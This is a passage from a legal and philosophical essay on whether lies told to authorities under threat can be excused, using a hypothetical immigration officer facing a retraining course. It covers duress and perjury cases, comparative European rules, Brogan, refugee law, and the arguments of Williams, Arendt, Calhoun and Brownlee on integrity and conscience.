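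Coleridge's argument about measuring lives loses most of its force in the officer's case, because a court can compare a false answer with the wrongful deportation of a refugee without valuing one person's life above another's. Parker's innocence has no close counterpart either. He was no part of the danger Dudley faced, whereas the ministry the officer deceives is also the one threatening her with prison or the retraining course. The ministry may still have a claim to the truth, and Kant, who would not allow a lie even to a murderer, would certainly say that it does. But the officer is not passing her trouble on to a bystander, unless her lie leads the ministry to suspect a colleague.

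The duty to accept a loss also applies to the officer, in a milder form. Coleridge's captains and soldiers had a duty to die because of the positions they held, and the officer holds a position too. If she can resign, it is not absurd to say that her office requires her to do so rather than deceive the people who gave it to her.

The surgeons' defence helps the officer less than it seems to. Robert Walker relied on a Canadian judge, Bertha Wilson, who wrote that the law can recognise a conflict between two legal duties but cannot let a person act on "the dictates of his conscience" when they conflict with a legal duty. In version B the officer has only her conscience to rely on. In version C she might say that the law obliges her to decide appeals fairly, and that she can go on doing so only if she lies. But that duty ends when she leaves the post, whereas the surgeons could not have discharged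 their duty to Jodie by leaving. Someone else would take over the officer's appeals, though perhaps less sympathetically.

The argument about the interested judge applies fully here, because it does not depend on anyone's death. The officer herself still estimates whether the course would really change her mind and whether she has any honest way out. The applicants in version C give her a better reason to lie, but they do not make her a disinterested judge of it, just as Dudley's family did not make him disinterested.

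Deception also makes the officer's judgment harder to check. Dudley, Stephens and Brooks described the killing openly on the day they landed at Falmouth, so five judges could consider whether it had been necessary. The surgeons asked before they acted. A jury can review a plea of necessity afterwards, as Stephen wanted, only if somebody finds out what was done, and if the officer lies well, the ministry never will.

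## Lies told to courts and officials under threat

English law has no special rule for people who lie to an authority because someone threatened them. A witness who lied out of fear pleads duress, as Hasan did for his burglary, and the jury applies much the same test. Elsewhere, legislators and judges have made specific rules for such lies, and many depend on whom the liar meant to protect.

### Two witnesses in Salford

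In April 1969, Wright and Mulligan fought in a Salford pub, and prosecutors charged Wright with wounding Mulligan. Their main witnesses, Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19, had both given statements to the police. But at the trial, Taylor denied knowing anyone named Wright, and Hudson claimed that the defendant was a different Wright from the one she knew. Wright went free, and both women then faced perjury charges.

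In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), a Court of Appeal case, the two defendants admitted lying when they gave evidence at Wright's trial. They said that soon after the fight that led to the trial, a group of men, including Farrell, who had a reputation for violence, approached Hudson and threatened to find her and cut her if she gave evidence against Wright. Hudson told Taylor, who had already heard similar warnings from other girls. When the two arrived to give evidence, Farrell was sitting in the gallery.

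The trial judge told the jury that none of this could amount to duress, even if it was all true, because nobody could have hurt the witnesses in a courtroom with police present. The jury convicted them, and they received conditional discharges. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It thought the threats were no less compelling if Farrell could carry them out in the streets that night, a view of immediacy that Lord Bingham later rejected in *Hasan*. It held that the jury should have decided whether the threats had overborne the witnesses' will, but no court ever found that Hudson and Taylor had acted under duress.

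The prosecution had also argued that they should have gone to the police. The judges accepted that a defendant loses the defence if she ignores a reasonable chance to make the threat ineffective. But they wanted juries to consider her age, her circumstances and any risk to her of asking for help.

In the same judgment the court remarked that a person cannot justify a crime "merely to secure his own peace of mind". The judges were discussing someone who commits a crime to end the threat of a future attack, when nothing forces him to act at that moment. They did not consider whether losing one's convictions is worse than losing one's peace of mind, so the remark does not directly cover the immigration officer in version B, who lies only to keep her convictions. But if relief from the fear of violence cannot justify a crime, an English judge would probably say the same about relief from a troubled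 conscience.

The judges hardly mentioned Mulligan. Wright, the man accused of wounding him, had escaped conviction after two witnesses lied, yet the judges did not ask how badly Mulligan was hurt or whether Wright was likely to hurt somebody else. They quoted Stephen's worry that criminals might "confer impunity upon their agents" by threatening them, but answered only that the law already allowed the defence of duress for perjury. His point has particular force for perjury, because a gang that frightens a witness into lying gains more than the single crime it would get by frightening a man into a burglary. It escapes punishment for its last crime and learns how to escape punishment for the next.

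### Jennifer Johnson

In October 1986 someone murdered two nine-year-old girls, Nicola Fellows and Karen Hadaway, in Brighton. The police suspected Russell Bishop, Jennifer Johnson's partner and the father of her small son. A blue sweatshirt linked to the murderer was found between the murder scene and the couple's flat, and Johnson told detectives that it was Bishop's. The next day she tried to withdraw her statement. In 1987 she signed two false statements, and at Bishop's trial that November she told the jury that the sweatshirt was not his and that the police had forged her initials.

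The jury acquitted Bishop. In February 1990 he kidnapped a seven-year-old girl, sexually assaulted her, strangled her and left her for dead. She survived and helped convict him. A second jury convicted him of the two murders only in 2018, after advances in DNA testing.

Johnson admitted her lies to the police in 2019. At her own trial in 2021 she pleaded duress, saying that Bishop had threatened to kill her and that his family had pressed her to change her story. According to the Court of Appeal's *Jennifer Nancy Johnson v Regina* (2022), the jury had to consider three matters:

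- whether she honestly believed, on reasonable grounds, that refusing to lie would lead almost at once to death or serious injury for her or her immediate family
- whether she had a chance to escape the threat that a reasonable person in her situation would have taken
- whether a reasonable person in her situation, sharing her characteristics, would have done what she did

The jury convicted Johnson of perjury and perverting the course of justice, and the judge sent her to prison for six years. The Court of Appeal refused her leave to appeal against the convictions and the sentence. It was not persuaded that the current law of duress fails women in violent and controlling relationships. Johnson said she would have welcomed police protection, but she had never asked for it and had earlier turned down a place in a women's refuge.

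Of the three matters, only the third could involve the harm the lie did to other people. A juror might think that a reasonable woman would lie about a pub fight to avoid a knife, but would refuse if her lie might free a man who had killed two children. But the judge's direction on that point lists only facts about Johnson, such as her age, her children, Bishop's treatment of her and her mental health, and does not mention anyone her lie might endanger. So a jury that believed her could have acquitted her without considering the families of the murdered girls. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, avoids this result by ruling out duress when the person intends a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid.

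Mr Justice Fraser (2021) did address the harm to others when he sentenced Johnson. In *R v Johnson Sentencing Remarks*, he told her that her perjury had put others "in harm's way" by leaving Bishop free to offend again. He also described what the acquittal had done to the girls' parents, one of whom died twenty years before Bishop's conviction. It is less clear how much of this harm was Johnson's doing. A prosecutor quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Jennifer Johnson’s lies to protect Russell Bishop were prosecutors’ nightmare* said that she was not responsible for what Bishop did in 1990, although the acquittal had given him the opportunity. The Court of Appeal said only that truthful evidence would have made a conviction in 1987 more likely.

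A defender of the English test could say that it treats the harm to other people correctly, because duress is about what we can fairly demand of a frightened person at the moment she lies. Johnson could not have known in 1987 what would happen in 1990, but she did know that the sweatshirt was Bishop's and that the murderer had worn it. If the danger to other people is obvious when someone lies, it is hard to see why a jury should ignore it when deciding what she could fairly have been expected to bear.

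Fraser did not believe in the threats. He found that Johnson had lied mainly because she "could not face life without him" and did not want to bring up two children alone. On that finding, she lied to avert Bishop's imprisonment and its effect on her own household. English law gives her no defence for that, but German and Italian lawyers could at least argue for one.

### Lying for a relative

German witnesses can often avoid having to choose between lying and harming a relative. An official leaflet, *Rights and obligations of witnesses*, explains that they need not testify against close relatives or answer questions that would incriminate them or a family member. It also warns that witnesses who have a right to remain silent still may not lie.

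Section 157 of the German Criminal Code allows courts to be lenient with a witness or expert who lied to save herself or a relative from a criminal penalty or from certain kinds of court-ordered detention. The English translation on the juris legal database gives the section the heading "Testimony under duress", but it can apply even if nobody threatened the witness. False testimony without an oath normally carries between three months and five years in prison, and perjury at least a year. The court may reduce the penalty under section 157, or impose none if the witness was not under oath.

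This provision covers fewer people than section 35, the general excuse, because it leaves out close friends. Johnson might have qualified, because she and Bishop had written to each other about marrying when he got out, and German law treats fiancés as relatives. Leniency is discretionary, so a judge could still have refused it. But the provision does not make leniency depend on what the relative has done or on whom the lie will harm.

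The neighbouring section 158 of the German code does take account of people harmed by the lie. It lets courts be lenient with witnesses who correct their false testimony, but a correction comes too late if the lie has already harmed somebody else. Section 157 also doesn't cover false accusation, which is a separate offence. A woman who gives her brother a false alibi can therefore ask for leniency, but if she protects him by falsely accusing a neighbour, she commits another crime, for which she can't get leniency under section 157.

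Article 384 of Italy's Penal Code is more generous because it leads to acquittal. It covers a list of offences against the administration of justice, committed by someone whom necessity compelled to save herself or a close relative from grave and unavoidable harm to liberty or honour. (English duress would not cover honour at all.)

The Corte di Cassazione's *10381-21* (2021), a ruling by an enlarged bench of Italy's highest court, concerned a lie told to the police after a car crash. In 2012 Nicola Tatti, who had no valid licence, caused a crash with two other cars in Sardinia and left without helping the people involved. His passenger, Lucie Fialova, told the police that she had been driving, and a court sentenced her to six months in prison for helping him evade investigation. She argued that she and Tatti lived together as a couple, but the Code's definition of close relatives, which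 included uncles and nieces, did not include unmarried partners.

The prosecutor opposed any extension of article 384 to unmarried couples who live together. After parliament created civil unions in 2016, legislators added civil partners to the list of close relatives but left out cohabiting couples, an omission that looked deliberate. Other courts had argued that marriage involves mutual duties, while cohabitation lasts only as long as both people want it to. They had also said article 384 was an exception to the ordinary law, and Italian judges may not extend exceptional rules by analogy.

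The enlarged bench of the Corte di Cassazione avoided this last obstacle by holding that the article provides an excuse. A justification would have required courts to balance the family's interests against the state's interest in catching offenders. Under an excuse, the lie remains wrongful, but the law cannot fairly demand the truth from a person torn between a legal duty and someone she loves. The judges regarded this as an instance of a general principle about blame, so they were free to apply it to similar cases. They thought the inner conflict was the same whether or not the couple had married. They sent Fialova's case back for another court to determine whether she and Tatti had been living together when she lied.

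Under this reasoning, the defence does not depend on how badly the people in the other cars were hurt. It also does not cover helpers. The ruling mentions an earlier decision that refused the excuse to an accomplice of the person it protected, so if Fialova had persuaded a friend to confirm her story, the friend would have needed his own excuse.

### Brogan's "no"

American federal law is much less forgiving, even towards people who lie only for themselves. In 1993 federal agents visited James Brogan, a former union officer, at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. He said "no". The agents then told him that the company's records showed otherwise and that lying to them was a crime, but he did not change his answer. A jury convicted him of taking the money and of making a false statement.

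Many federal appeal courts had recognised an exception to the federal false-statements statute for the "exculpatory no", a bare denial of guilt. The US Supreme Court abolished the exception in *Brogan v. United States* (1998), where Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the statute covered "any" false statement. Brogan's lawyers had argued that a guilty suspect faces a "cruel trilemma" of confessing, keeping silent or lying. Scalia replied that a suspect always has a lawful alternative to lying, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets him refuse to incriminate himself, and that the amendment does not confer "a privilege to lie". He called extending sympathy to people who already have a right to silence a kind of "compassion inflation".

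This argument is weakest on the value of silence. Brogan said that a suspect may reasonably fear that investigators will use his silence against him. Scalia replied that such pressure has never excused a lie. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Law*, a briefing for members of Congress, concluded that the ruling was likely to worsen the suspect's dilemma, and that prosecutors could use the false-statement law to convict people whose original crime they could not prove. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but wrote separately about how much power it gave officials. Justices Stevens and Breyer dissented and would have kept the exception that many lower courts had accepted.

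Even the abolished exception favoured self-protection, because it covered a person's denial of his own guilt. It would not have covered Brogan if the agents had asked whether a colleague had taken money and he had lied to protect the colleague.

### Questions an employer may not ask

German labour courts recognise something close to a privilege to lie for job applicants. Gregor Thüsing, who directs a labour-law institute in Bonn, says an applicant may give a false answer to a question that the employer had no right to ask. German lawyers call this the *Recht zur Lüge* (right to lie). A chart in the IWW Institut's *Anfechtung des Arbeitsvertrags* applies it to a questionnaire with unlawful questions about religion and sexual orientation. TU Dresden's *Bewerbungsgespräch*, a guide by the university's staff council, applies it to pregnancy, which a woman may lie about even if the law would at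 first forbid her to do the job because she is pregnant.

The rule applies even if nobody has threatened the applicant. Its main effect is to stop the employer from later using the lie to end her employment, and it is not a criminal defence. The clearest example is *6 AZR 339/11* (2012), a judgment of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court. An engineer had applied to teach at a state school and signed a form declaring, as required, that prosecutors had not investigated him in the previous three years. After he started work, the school received an anonymous letter alleging that he was under suspicion of child abuse. The authorities asked the prosecutors, who sent a list of five closed investigations into alleged offences such as trespass and bodily injury. None was for child abuse, and he had not known about two of them. The state dismissed him for the false declaration.

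The court held the dismissal void. Under the data-protection law that applied, a public employer could collect personal information only if it needed it, meaning that it had a legitimate interest in the answer and the applicant's interest in secrecy did not outweigh that interest. The state could ask about current investigations that cast doubt on a person's fitness for the job, but it could not ask an unlimited question about closed ones, because the man was still presumed innocent. In *Anfechtung* (2014), the same court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, went further and held that an applicant to the prison service need not mention convictions that had been deleted from the criminal register.

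The teacher's lie was self-regarding, and it might have endangered children. Unlike the English and Italian judges, the Bundesarbeitsgericht used a test that could take the children into account, since their safety was part of the state's interest in hiring suitable teachers. The court also noted that the state, which had relied only on the lie, could have investigated the incidents behind the closed cases and perhaps found him unfit to teach.

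Of these rules, those on questions about belief come closest to the immigration officer's interview. Employers who reject applicants because of their religion may have to pay compensation. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 49/25* (2026), a company that screened airport passengers lost its appeal in such a dispute. But some questions about belief may be lawful. The IWW Institut treats membership of Scientology separately where the job is senior or the employer has an ideological purpose.

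The best argument for the right to lie, which Scalia dismissed, is that refusing to answer can reveal nearly as much as an honest answer. When an employer asks an applicant about her religion, for example, a right to remain silent does not protect her. The American and German rules are still compatible, because federal agents were entitled to ask Brogan about the money.

Oddly, the German approach would give the officer a better claim to lie when only her own convictions are at stake than when refugees depend on her. The Bundesarbeitsgericht said that fitness for public office includes an inner readiness to carry out one's duties according to the constitution, respecting citizens' freedoms and the rule of law. A ministry may therefore ask about some convictions. In version C the officer still decides appeals, and what she does when the evidence is evenly balanced plainly bears on her work.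 In version B she decides nothing, so the ministry has much less reason to ask.

### Refugees with false papers

Refugees often have to deceive an authority to reach safety. Article 31 of the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to penalise them for entering or staying illegally, provided that they came directly from a place where their life or freedom was threatened, report to the authorities without delay and show good cause. Since the Convention protects people persecuted for their religion or political opinion, some who rely on it are saving both their lives and their convictions.

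In *Adimi* (1999) the English High Court held that Article 31 of the Refugee Convention covers the use of forged passports, though the article does not mention them. Lord Justice Simon Brown reasoned that visa requirements and fines on airlines that carry passengers without papers had made it nearly impossible for refugees to reach a safe country without false documents. Parliament then gave refugees a defence to a list of document offences. In *Asfaw* (2008) the House of Lords extended protection beyond that list by three votes to two. An Ethiopian woman had passed through Heathrow and tried to fly on to the United States with a false passport. Prosecutors charged her with using the passport and with trying to obtain a flight by deception. The majority thought that the deception charge should not strip her of the protection she had against the passport charge.

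Article 31 of the Refugee Convention protects refugees, but it does not cover a citizen who forges a passport for one, however urgent the danger. The Supreme Court of Canada has protected some people who help refugees. In *B010* (2015), the government wanted to treat several asylum seekers as people smugglers because they had stood watch or worked in the engine room of the ship that brought them. The court held that people who help one another as they flee together to safety, without seeking to profit, are not smugglers. In *Appulonappa*, decided the same day, it found Canada's smuggling offence unconstitutional to the extent that it applied to family members and people giving humanitarian aid. The second ruling protects someone who acts purely for strangers, but it rests on Canada's constitution, not on Article 31.

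### Why lying for strangers is harder to excuse

The rules differ a good deal in what they forgive and why:

| Rule | Whom the liar may protect | What the liar gains | Does harm to others count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English duress | Herself, her family, people close to her or those she is responsible for | Acquittal | Only if jurors think of it when judging what a reasonable person would do |
| German section 157 | Herself or a relative | A lower penalty or none | Only through the judge's discretion |
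| Italian article 384 | Herself, a close relative or, since 2021, a live-in partner | Acquittal | No |
| US false-statement law after *Brogan* | Nobody, unless a general defence applies | Nothing | Not relevant |
| German rule on job questions | The applicant | The employer cannot dismiss her for the lie | Yes, as part of the employer's interest |
| Refugee Convention, Article 31 | The refugee | No penalty for illegal entry | No |

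Apart from the American rule, all of these treat people who lie for themselves or their families more leniently than people who lie for strangers. The Canadian rulings show that this pattern is not universal. It is also limited to special rules and excuses, so a person who lies to save a stranger may still plead necessity as a justification where the law allows it.

That plea often fails for a reason peculiar to lies told to courts and the police. A justification requires the liar to have averted an evil. If she gives a guilty stranger a false alibi, she has averted his lawful punishment, which the court is there to impose and can hardly call an evil. Fialova had the same problem, since the harm threatening Tatti was a prosecution he had brought on himself. An excuse avoids this problem because the court need not approve of the result. But if excuses are limited to lies told for family, someone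 who lies for a guilty stranger has no plea left.

The Corte di Cassazione gave two reasons for forgiving lies of this kind. They were the old principle that nobody has to accuse himself, which Italian lawyers connect with an instinct to preserve one's liberty and honour, and the force of family feeling. There is also a practical reason to limit the excuse to a small circle of people. Trials depend on reluctant witnesses, and many of them could claim sympathy for the accused if that were enough to excuse a lie. Courts can verify a marriage more easily than they can verify sympathy, and even for unmarried partners the Italian judges demanded rigorous proof that the couple lived together.

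The Italian court's reasoning applies beyond the limit the court set. If Fialova deserved acquittal because her inner conflict was the same as a wife's, so does a man torn over his oldest friend, or a woman who has hidden a stranger in her attic for a year and come to love him. The judges could reasonably answer that the law has to draw a line somewhere, but they would then be conceding that some people outside the line are no more blameworthy than people inside it.

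Relatives are also poor judges of whether a lie is necessary. Johnson wanted Bishop at home, which gave her a strong reason not to think about what he had done. Someone who lies for a stranger usually has less to gain and may have thought harder about whether the stranger deserves help. That person can still be wrong, and some people lie for strangers out of loyalty to a gang or a cause. But a rule that excuses lies because affection distorts judgment will tend to excuse the lies we have most reason to distrust.

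Forgiving a relative's lie can still be fair, but all this suggests that courts should ask what the lie was likely to do to other people, as the drafters of the Rome Statute did for duress and the German labour judges did for unlawful questions. The answer might change little for someone like Fialova, but it ought to weigh heavily for someone like Johnson, even if the threats were real.

The officer in version C lies partly for strangers, so she will probably need a justification. The problem of lawful outcomes also affects her. A court can recognise deporting a genuine refugee as an evil, but some of the applicants she helps when the evidence is evenly balanced will not be refugees, and the ministry may be entitled to send them home.

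## Whether a threat to one's values is a threat to oneself

In version B of the officer's case, no applicant depends on her lie, and if the retraining course changes anyone, it changes only her. So her necessity seems self-regarding. She might object that she rarely thinks about herself, and that she cares about people who fled for their lives and cannot prove it. To judge her objection, we need to know what a person loses when she loses a value, and whether the loss harms her.

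### Having a value and caring about oneself

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, addressed a similar confusion in a 1726 sermon, *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*. Some of his contemporaries held that everyone acts from self-love, because a person's desires are always her own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying them. Butler replied that self-love is the general desire for one's own happiness, and that people also have affections for "particular external objects", such as food, revenge or a neighbour's good. If these affections counted as self-love just because they belong to the person who has them, every possible action would come from self-love and the word would be useless for telling motives apart. He gave the example of a man who rushes into certain ruin to satisfy a passing desire, which is his own but which nobody would call self-love.

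A person's interests need not be about that person. The officer's conviction, for example, is about refugees. We cannot infer that she is looking after herself just because the values she protects are her own, but we cannot infer that she is looking after refugees either. If a man fights off a thief to keep a photograph of his daughter, she is no safer for his keeping it, and the loss would have been his.

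The officer wants to go on being someone who holds her conviction. This is a desire about herself, though not for her own advantage, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Butler's categories. She isn't trying to help a refugee, since in version B the lie does nothing for any refugee. Nor is she seeking her own happiness, since she would probably have a quieter life after the course. Whether her desire makes her necessity self-regarding depends on whether ceasing to be that person would harm her.

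### Commitments that make a life one's own

Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, gives the best reason for thinking that a threat to one's values is a threat to oneself. He held that some commitments are so central that they give a person's life its individual character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* explains that a person who gives up such a commitment loses their grip on that character. Williams wrote that without projects and desires to drive him forward, "it is unclear why I should go on at all."

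His best-known example comes from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate over whether the right act is whichever produces the most welfare overall. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He is in poor health, and his wife has to support him and their small children, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and the job will otherwise go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

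A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, even if refusing did no good. He argued that George's actions come from his convictions, and that a theory that requires him to set those convictions aside whenever doing so would have better consequences cuts him off from his own actions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, in the most literal sense.

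One can build an argument about version B from these materials:

1. Some convictions are central to who a person is.
2. Losing such a conviction is a serious harm to that person, whatever it does to anyone else.
3. The officer's conviction is one of these, and the course would probably remove it.
4. So the harm that her lie averts would have fallen on her.

The third premise is less secure than it looks. A view about what to do when the evidence is evenly balanced might be central to an officer's life, or it might be a professional opinion that she would readily give up after hearing a good argument. She could be wrong about which it is, since people can be ignorant of what matters most to them or deceive themselves about it.

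Derek Parfit, an English philosopher of personal identity, illustrates the second premise with a young Russian nobleman who plans to give away wealth he will receive later, but expects to have lost his ideals by then. He asks his wife to promise to hold him to the plan, even if he later begs her not to. He regards his ideals as essential to him and wants her to think, if he loses them, that the man she married no longer exists. If he is right, a retraining course that succeeds in changing someone's ideals has something in common with killing that person.

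Parfit's own account of survival makes this hard to accept literally. Parfit (1973) compared the survival of a person to that of a nation, which consists of continuities such as those of its people and political system. The Norman Conquest weakened those continuities in England, and once we know how much, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. An officer who changes her mind about the benefit of the doubt loses something, but she keeps her memories, her friends and most of her other opinions, so she loses much less than her life. The nobleman is also worried about whether the poor will get the money. If he had nothing to give away, just as the officer in version B has no appeals to decide, it would be much less clear why he needed his wife's promise.

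Whether the course threatens her depends largely on how it works. Suppose it consists of case files showing that officers who gave applicants the benefit of the doubt often let in men who had tortured other applicants. If she reads the files and changes her mind, it is odd to say that the ministry has injured her. People revise deep convictions for good reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Victoria Davion's argument that someone can change radically and still keep her integrity. If the course instead works by exhaustion and humiliation, it harms her even if her new opinion is correct, because it damages her ability to judge for herself. The self-regarding case for deception is therefore much stronger when she is protecting that ability than when she is protecting a particular belief.

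Even if every premise holds, George is a weak precedent for lying. He openly refuses the older man's offer of a job and stays poor. Williams defends a person's freedom not to do something his convictions forbid. The officer already has a similar freedom, since she can refuse the course and resign. But she wants to keep both her conviction and her post, so she needs a permission to deceive, which nothing in George's story supports.

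### The charge of self-indulgence

Some of Williams's critics objected that if a worse man will take the job, George's refusal looks like a way of keeping himself blameless while other people suffer for it. Jonathan Glover described this as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams (1981) tried to work out what the accusation means and when it is fair.

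Calling someone self-indulgent cannot simply mean that he acted on principle and made things worse. A man who dies doing what he takes to be his duty, in a project that was never going to help anyone, may be a fool, but we don't call him self-indulgent. Williams suspected that this is partly because the man himself loses so much. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. One of them might abandon a person who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, because he cherishes a picture of himself as a benevolent man.

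According to Williams, self-indulgent people care less about other people than about themselves caring about other people. He contrasts a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Where a generous person would think about what somebody needs, the self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought.

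Williams denied that integrity is a virtue, because it supplies no motive of its own. People who show integrity act from the motives that are most deeply theirs, and they think about whatever those motives concern. If integrity came with a thought of its own, he argued, that thought could only be about oneself. He made a similar point about the phrase "not through me", which people use when they refuse to take part in an evil that will happen anyway. The phrase expresses no motive in itself, and the motive behind it may be fear, pride or a respectable horror of the act.

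On this account George is not self-indulgent as long as he is thinking about weapons, and neither is the officer in version C if she is thinking about applicants. In version B she is harder to defend against that charge, because thoughts about refugees give her no reason to lie at this particular interview. Her only remaining reason seems to be a thought about her own convictions. Williams's account of central commitments explains why the loss would be hers, but his account of self-indulgence explains why we might think less of her for dwelling on it.

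The officer can fairly reply that not every thought about oneself is vain. Williams himself did not fault a man who asks what a generous person would do and then does it, because that man takes no pleasure in his own virtue. Someone who dreads dementia is thinking about herself, but nobody accuses her of admiring her own mind. The officer may dread the course in much the same way. Still, her lie makes the charge harder to answer. Williams gave weight, though only as evidence, to whether a person loses something by acting on principle. George loses wages, while the officer loses nothing unless she is caught.

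### Arendt's objection to conscience

Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, thought that the trouble went deeper than vanity. In her essay "Civil Disobedience", reprinted in *Crises of the Republic* (1972), she argued that conscience as such is concerned with the self. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Conscience tells a person not to do what she could not live with afterwards.
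2. The reason it gives is that she will have to live with herself, so it appeals to her interest in herself.
3. Other people may be able to live quite comfortably with what she cannot.
4. So her conscience may be a reason for her, but it is no justification that she can offer to the rest of the community.

Arendt took the first two steps from Socrates. When he said that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, she thought he meant better for *him*, because a wrongdoer has to live with a wrongdoer, himself, for the rest of his life. Her modern example was Henry David Thoreau, who spent a night in jail for refusing to pay tax to a government that permitted slavery. Thoreau held that a man has no duty to devote himself to ending even an enormous wrong, but must at least wash his hands of it. Arendt contrasted him with Abraham Lincoln, who hated slavery but distinguished his personal wish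 that everyone be free from his official duty to save the Union. For the third step, she quoted a lawyer who complained that Ross Barnett, the segregationist governor of Mississippi, also believed deeply in his cause and was willing to go to jail. If conscience is what counts, the lawyer argued, it is hard to see why Martin Luther King had a stronger legal position.

The weak point is the second step, as Butler had already recognized. That Thoreau could not live with paying the tax is a fact about Thoreau, but his reason was what slaveholders were doing to slaves. If all he wanted was to be at peace with himself, he should have been willing to take a pill that would make him comfortable with slavery. He would surely have refused it, because he believed that slavery was wrong and that the pill would stop him seeing this.

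The retraining course is much like that pill. Afterwards the officer would be at peace with herself, so if conscience were only an interest in inner harmony, hers should give her a reason to enrol. Her resistance suggests that she cares about something else, presumably about being right. Other people can share that reason. But this still does not make version B a case of protecting others, since a person can want to go on believing the truth even if the belief benefits nobody.

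A follower of Arendt could answer that the harmony she had in mind belongs to people who think, and that a course which stops someone thinking would destroy it. In *Our Concern With Ourselves*, Berkowitz (2026) points to a later essay in which Arendt treats conscience as a by-product of thinking. When everyone else is swept along, those who think become conspicuous by refusing to join in, and their refusal becomes a kind of political action. This argument covers many dissenters but not the officer, because she has taken care not to be conspicuous and appears to everyone in the ministry to have joined in.

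(The argument also applies mainly to secular consciences. Arendt accepted that believers who heard the voice of God in their conscience took it as an objective command. Laffin, writing on Martin Luther, adds that Luther's kind of conscience depends on instruction in the word of God, which other people share, so that it is less cut off from politics.)

Arendt was harsher still about secrecy. She saw "all the difference in the world" between a criminal who avoids the public eye and a disobedient citizen who defies the law openly. The criminal wants to make an exception for himself and get away with it, whereas civil disobedients act together and on behalf of a group. The officer acts alone and, like the criminal, wants to get away with it. But Arendt was writing about protest in the United States, where protesters could usually survive being noticed. And Thoreau himself kept quiet about the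 help he gave to escaped slaves.

Thoreau also had advice for people in the officer's position. In *Civil Disobedience* (1849), he tells a tax-gatherer who asks what to do to resign. A few lines later he asks whether there is not "a sort of blood shed when the conscience is wounded". On this view, injury to the conscience is real and serious, but an official can avoid it by resigning. This is awkward for the officer in version B, because resigning would let her keep her convictions without lying.

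### Hiding a conviction from other people

Cheshire Calhoun, an American philosopher, thinks integrity involves other people, so losing a conviction is not just a private matter. On her account, a person of integrity stands for something in front of others. She belongs to a community trying to work out what is worth doing, and she treats her own best judgment as one that ought to matter to them. Someone who lies about her views, conceals them or recants under pressure normally fails to treat her judgment that way. It follows that if the officer lies at the interview, she keeps her belief but loses the integrity that made it worth keeping, because the lie is itself a failure of integrity.

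Calhoun allows for exceptions, "absent a special sort of story", and the officer has a story. The ministry is questioning her to find out who holds the disloyal view so that it can get rid of the view. It isn't deliberating with her about what to do when the evidence is evenly balanced, so she cannot easily let it down as a fellow deliberator. Weithman (1995), reviewing Calhoun's article, asks who the community includes, and points out that her own examples are Luther and Galileo, whose judgments came to matter to people centuries later. (Galileo recanted before the Inquisition.) If the officer argues for her view with colleagues she trusts and lies only to the interviewer, she may be standing for something in front of the people who count. If she hides it from everyone, Calhoun's criticism seems right.

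Weithman also objects that standing by one's judgment is a virtue only if the judgment is true. If the officer is wrong about the benefit of the doubt, then on his view she has no integrity to protect in this matter, and the course might even be good for her. That seems too strict, because we often credit people with integrity while disagreeing with them. But the objection does show that her plea assumes her conviction is worth saving.

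Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher who has written at length on civil disobedience, goes further than Calhoun. She makes openness part of what it is to have a sincere moral conviction in the first place. Brownlee (2015), in *Reply to Critics*, sets out four conditions:

- The person acts consistently with the conviction.
- She judges other people by it as well as herself.
- She does not evade the consequences of holding it.
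- She makes an effort to discuss it with others.

The officer meets the first two, at least as far as she can in a desk job. But by lying she evades the consequences and tells the ministry the opposite of what she thinks. If Brownlee is right, the conviction she claims to be protecting may not be sincere, and a plea of necessity based on it would fail.

Thomas Hill, another philosopher, answered with a variation on the case of Thomas More, who was beheaded for refusing to accept Henry VIII as head of the Church. In Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons*, More keeps quiet about his opinion for as long as he can. Hill imagines a luckier More who conceals it successfully and dies in his bed. Hill says this man's conviction was surely just as sincere. Brownlee replies that the lucky More is not fully committed to his stand, because he cares more about his family than about the question of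 supremacy. When someone has no chance to speak up, for instance because he lives alone on an island, she asks whether he would defend his view and accept the consequences if he could.

That reply doesn't transfer well to the officer. The lucky More hides his conviction for the sake of something else, while she hides hers in order to keep it. The real More could accept the consequences and die with his belief intact, but if she accepts them, she goes on a course and stops believing. It is strange to test her sincerity in a way she can pass only by giving up the conviction, and the same test would count against anybody whose opponents prefer conversion to punishment. Brownlee could reply that the officer was free to resign publicly, which would satisfy all four conditions and leave her convictions alone. This is a good answer to the question of whether she needed to lie, but it doesn't address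 whether she was sincere.

Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, objects more generally that Brownlee's definition excludes many core beliefs that we would ordinarily call convictions. Openness seems better described as evidence of conviction. We have little doubt that someone means what she says if she loses her job rather than deny it. If she denies what she thinks and keeps the job, we have only her word for what she believes, and she has just shown that she is willing to lie about it.

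The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished sincerity from openness. He saw civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority, so it has to be public, "not covert or secretive" (*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*). In *A Theory of Justice* he contrasted it with conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys a direct order and the authorities know about it, though she may not be trying to persuade anyone. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag. He called hidden refusal conscientious evasion, and his example was secretly breaking a law that required people to return fugitive slaves.

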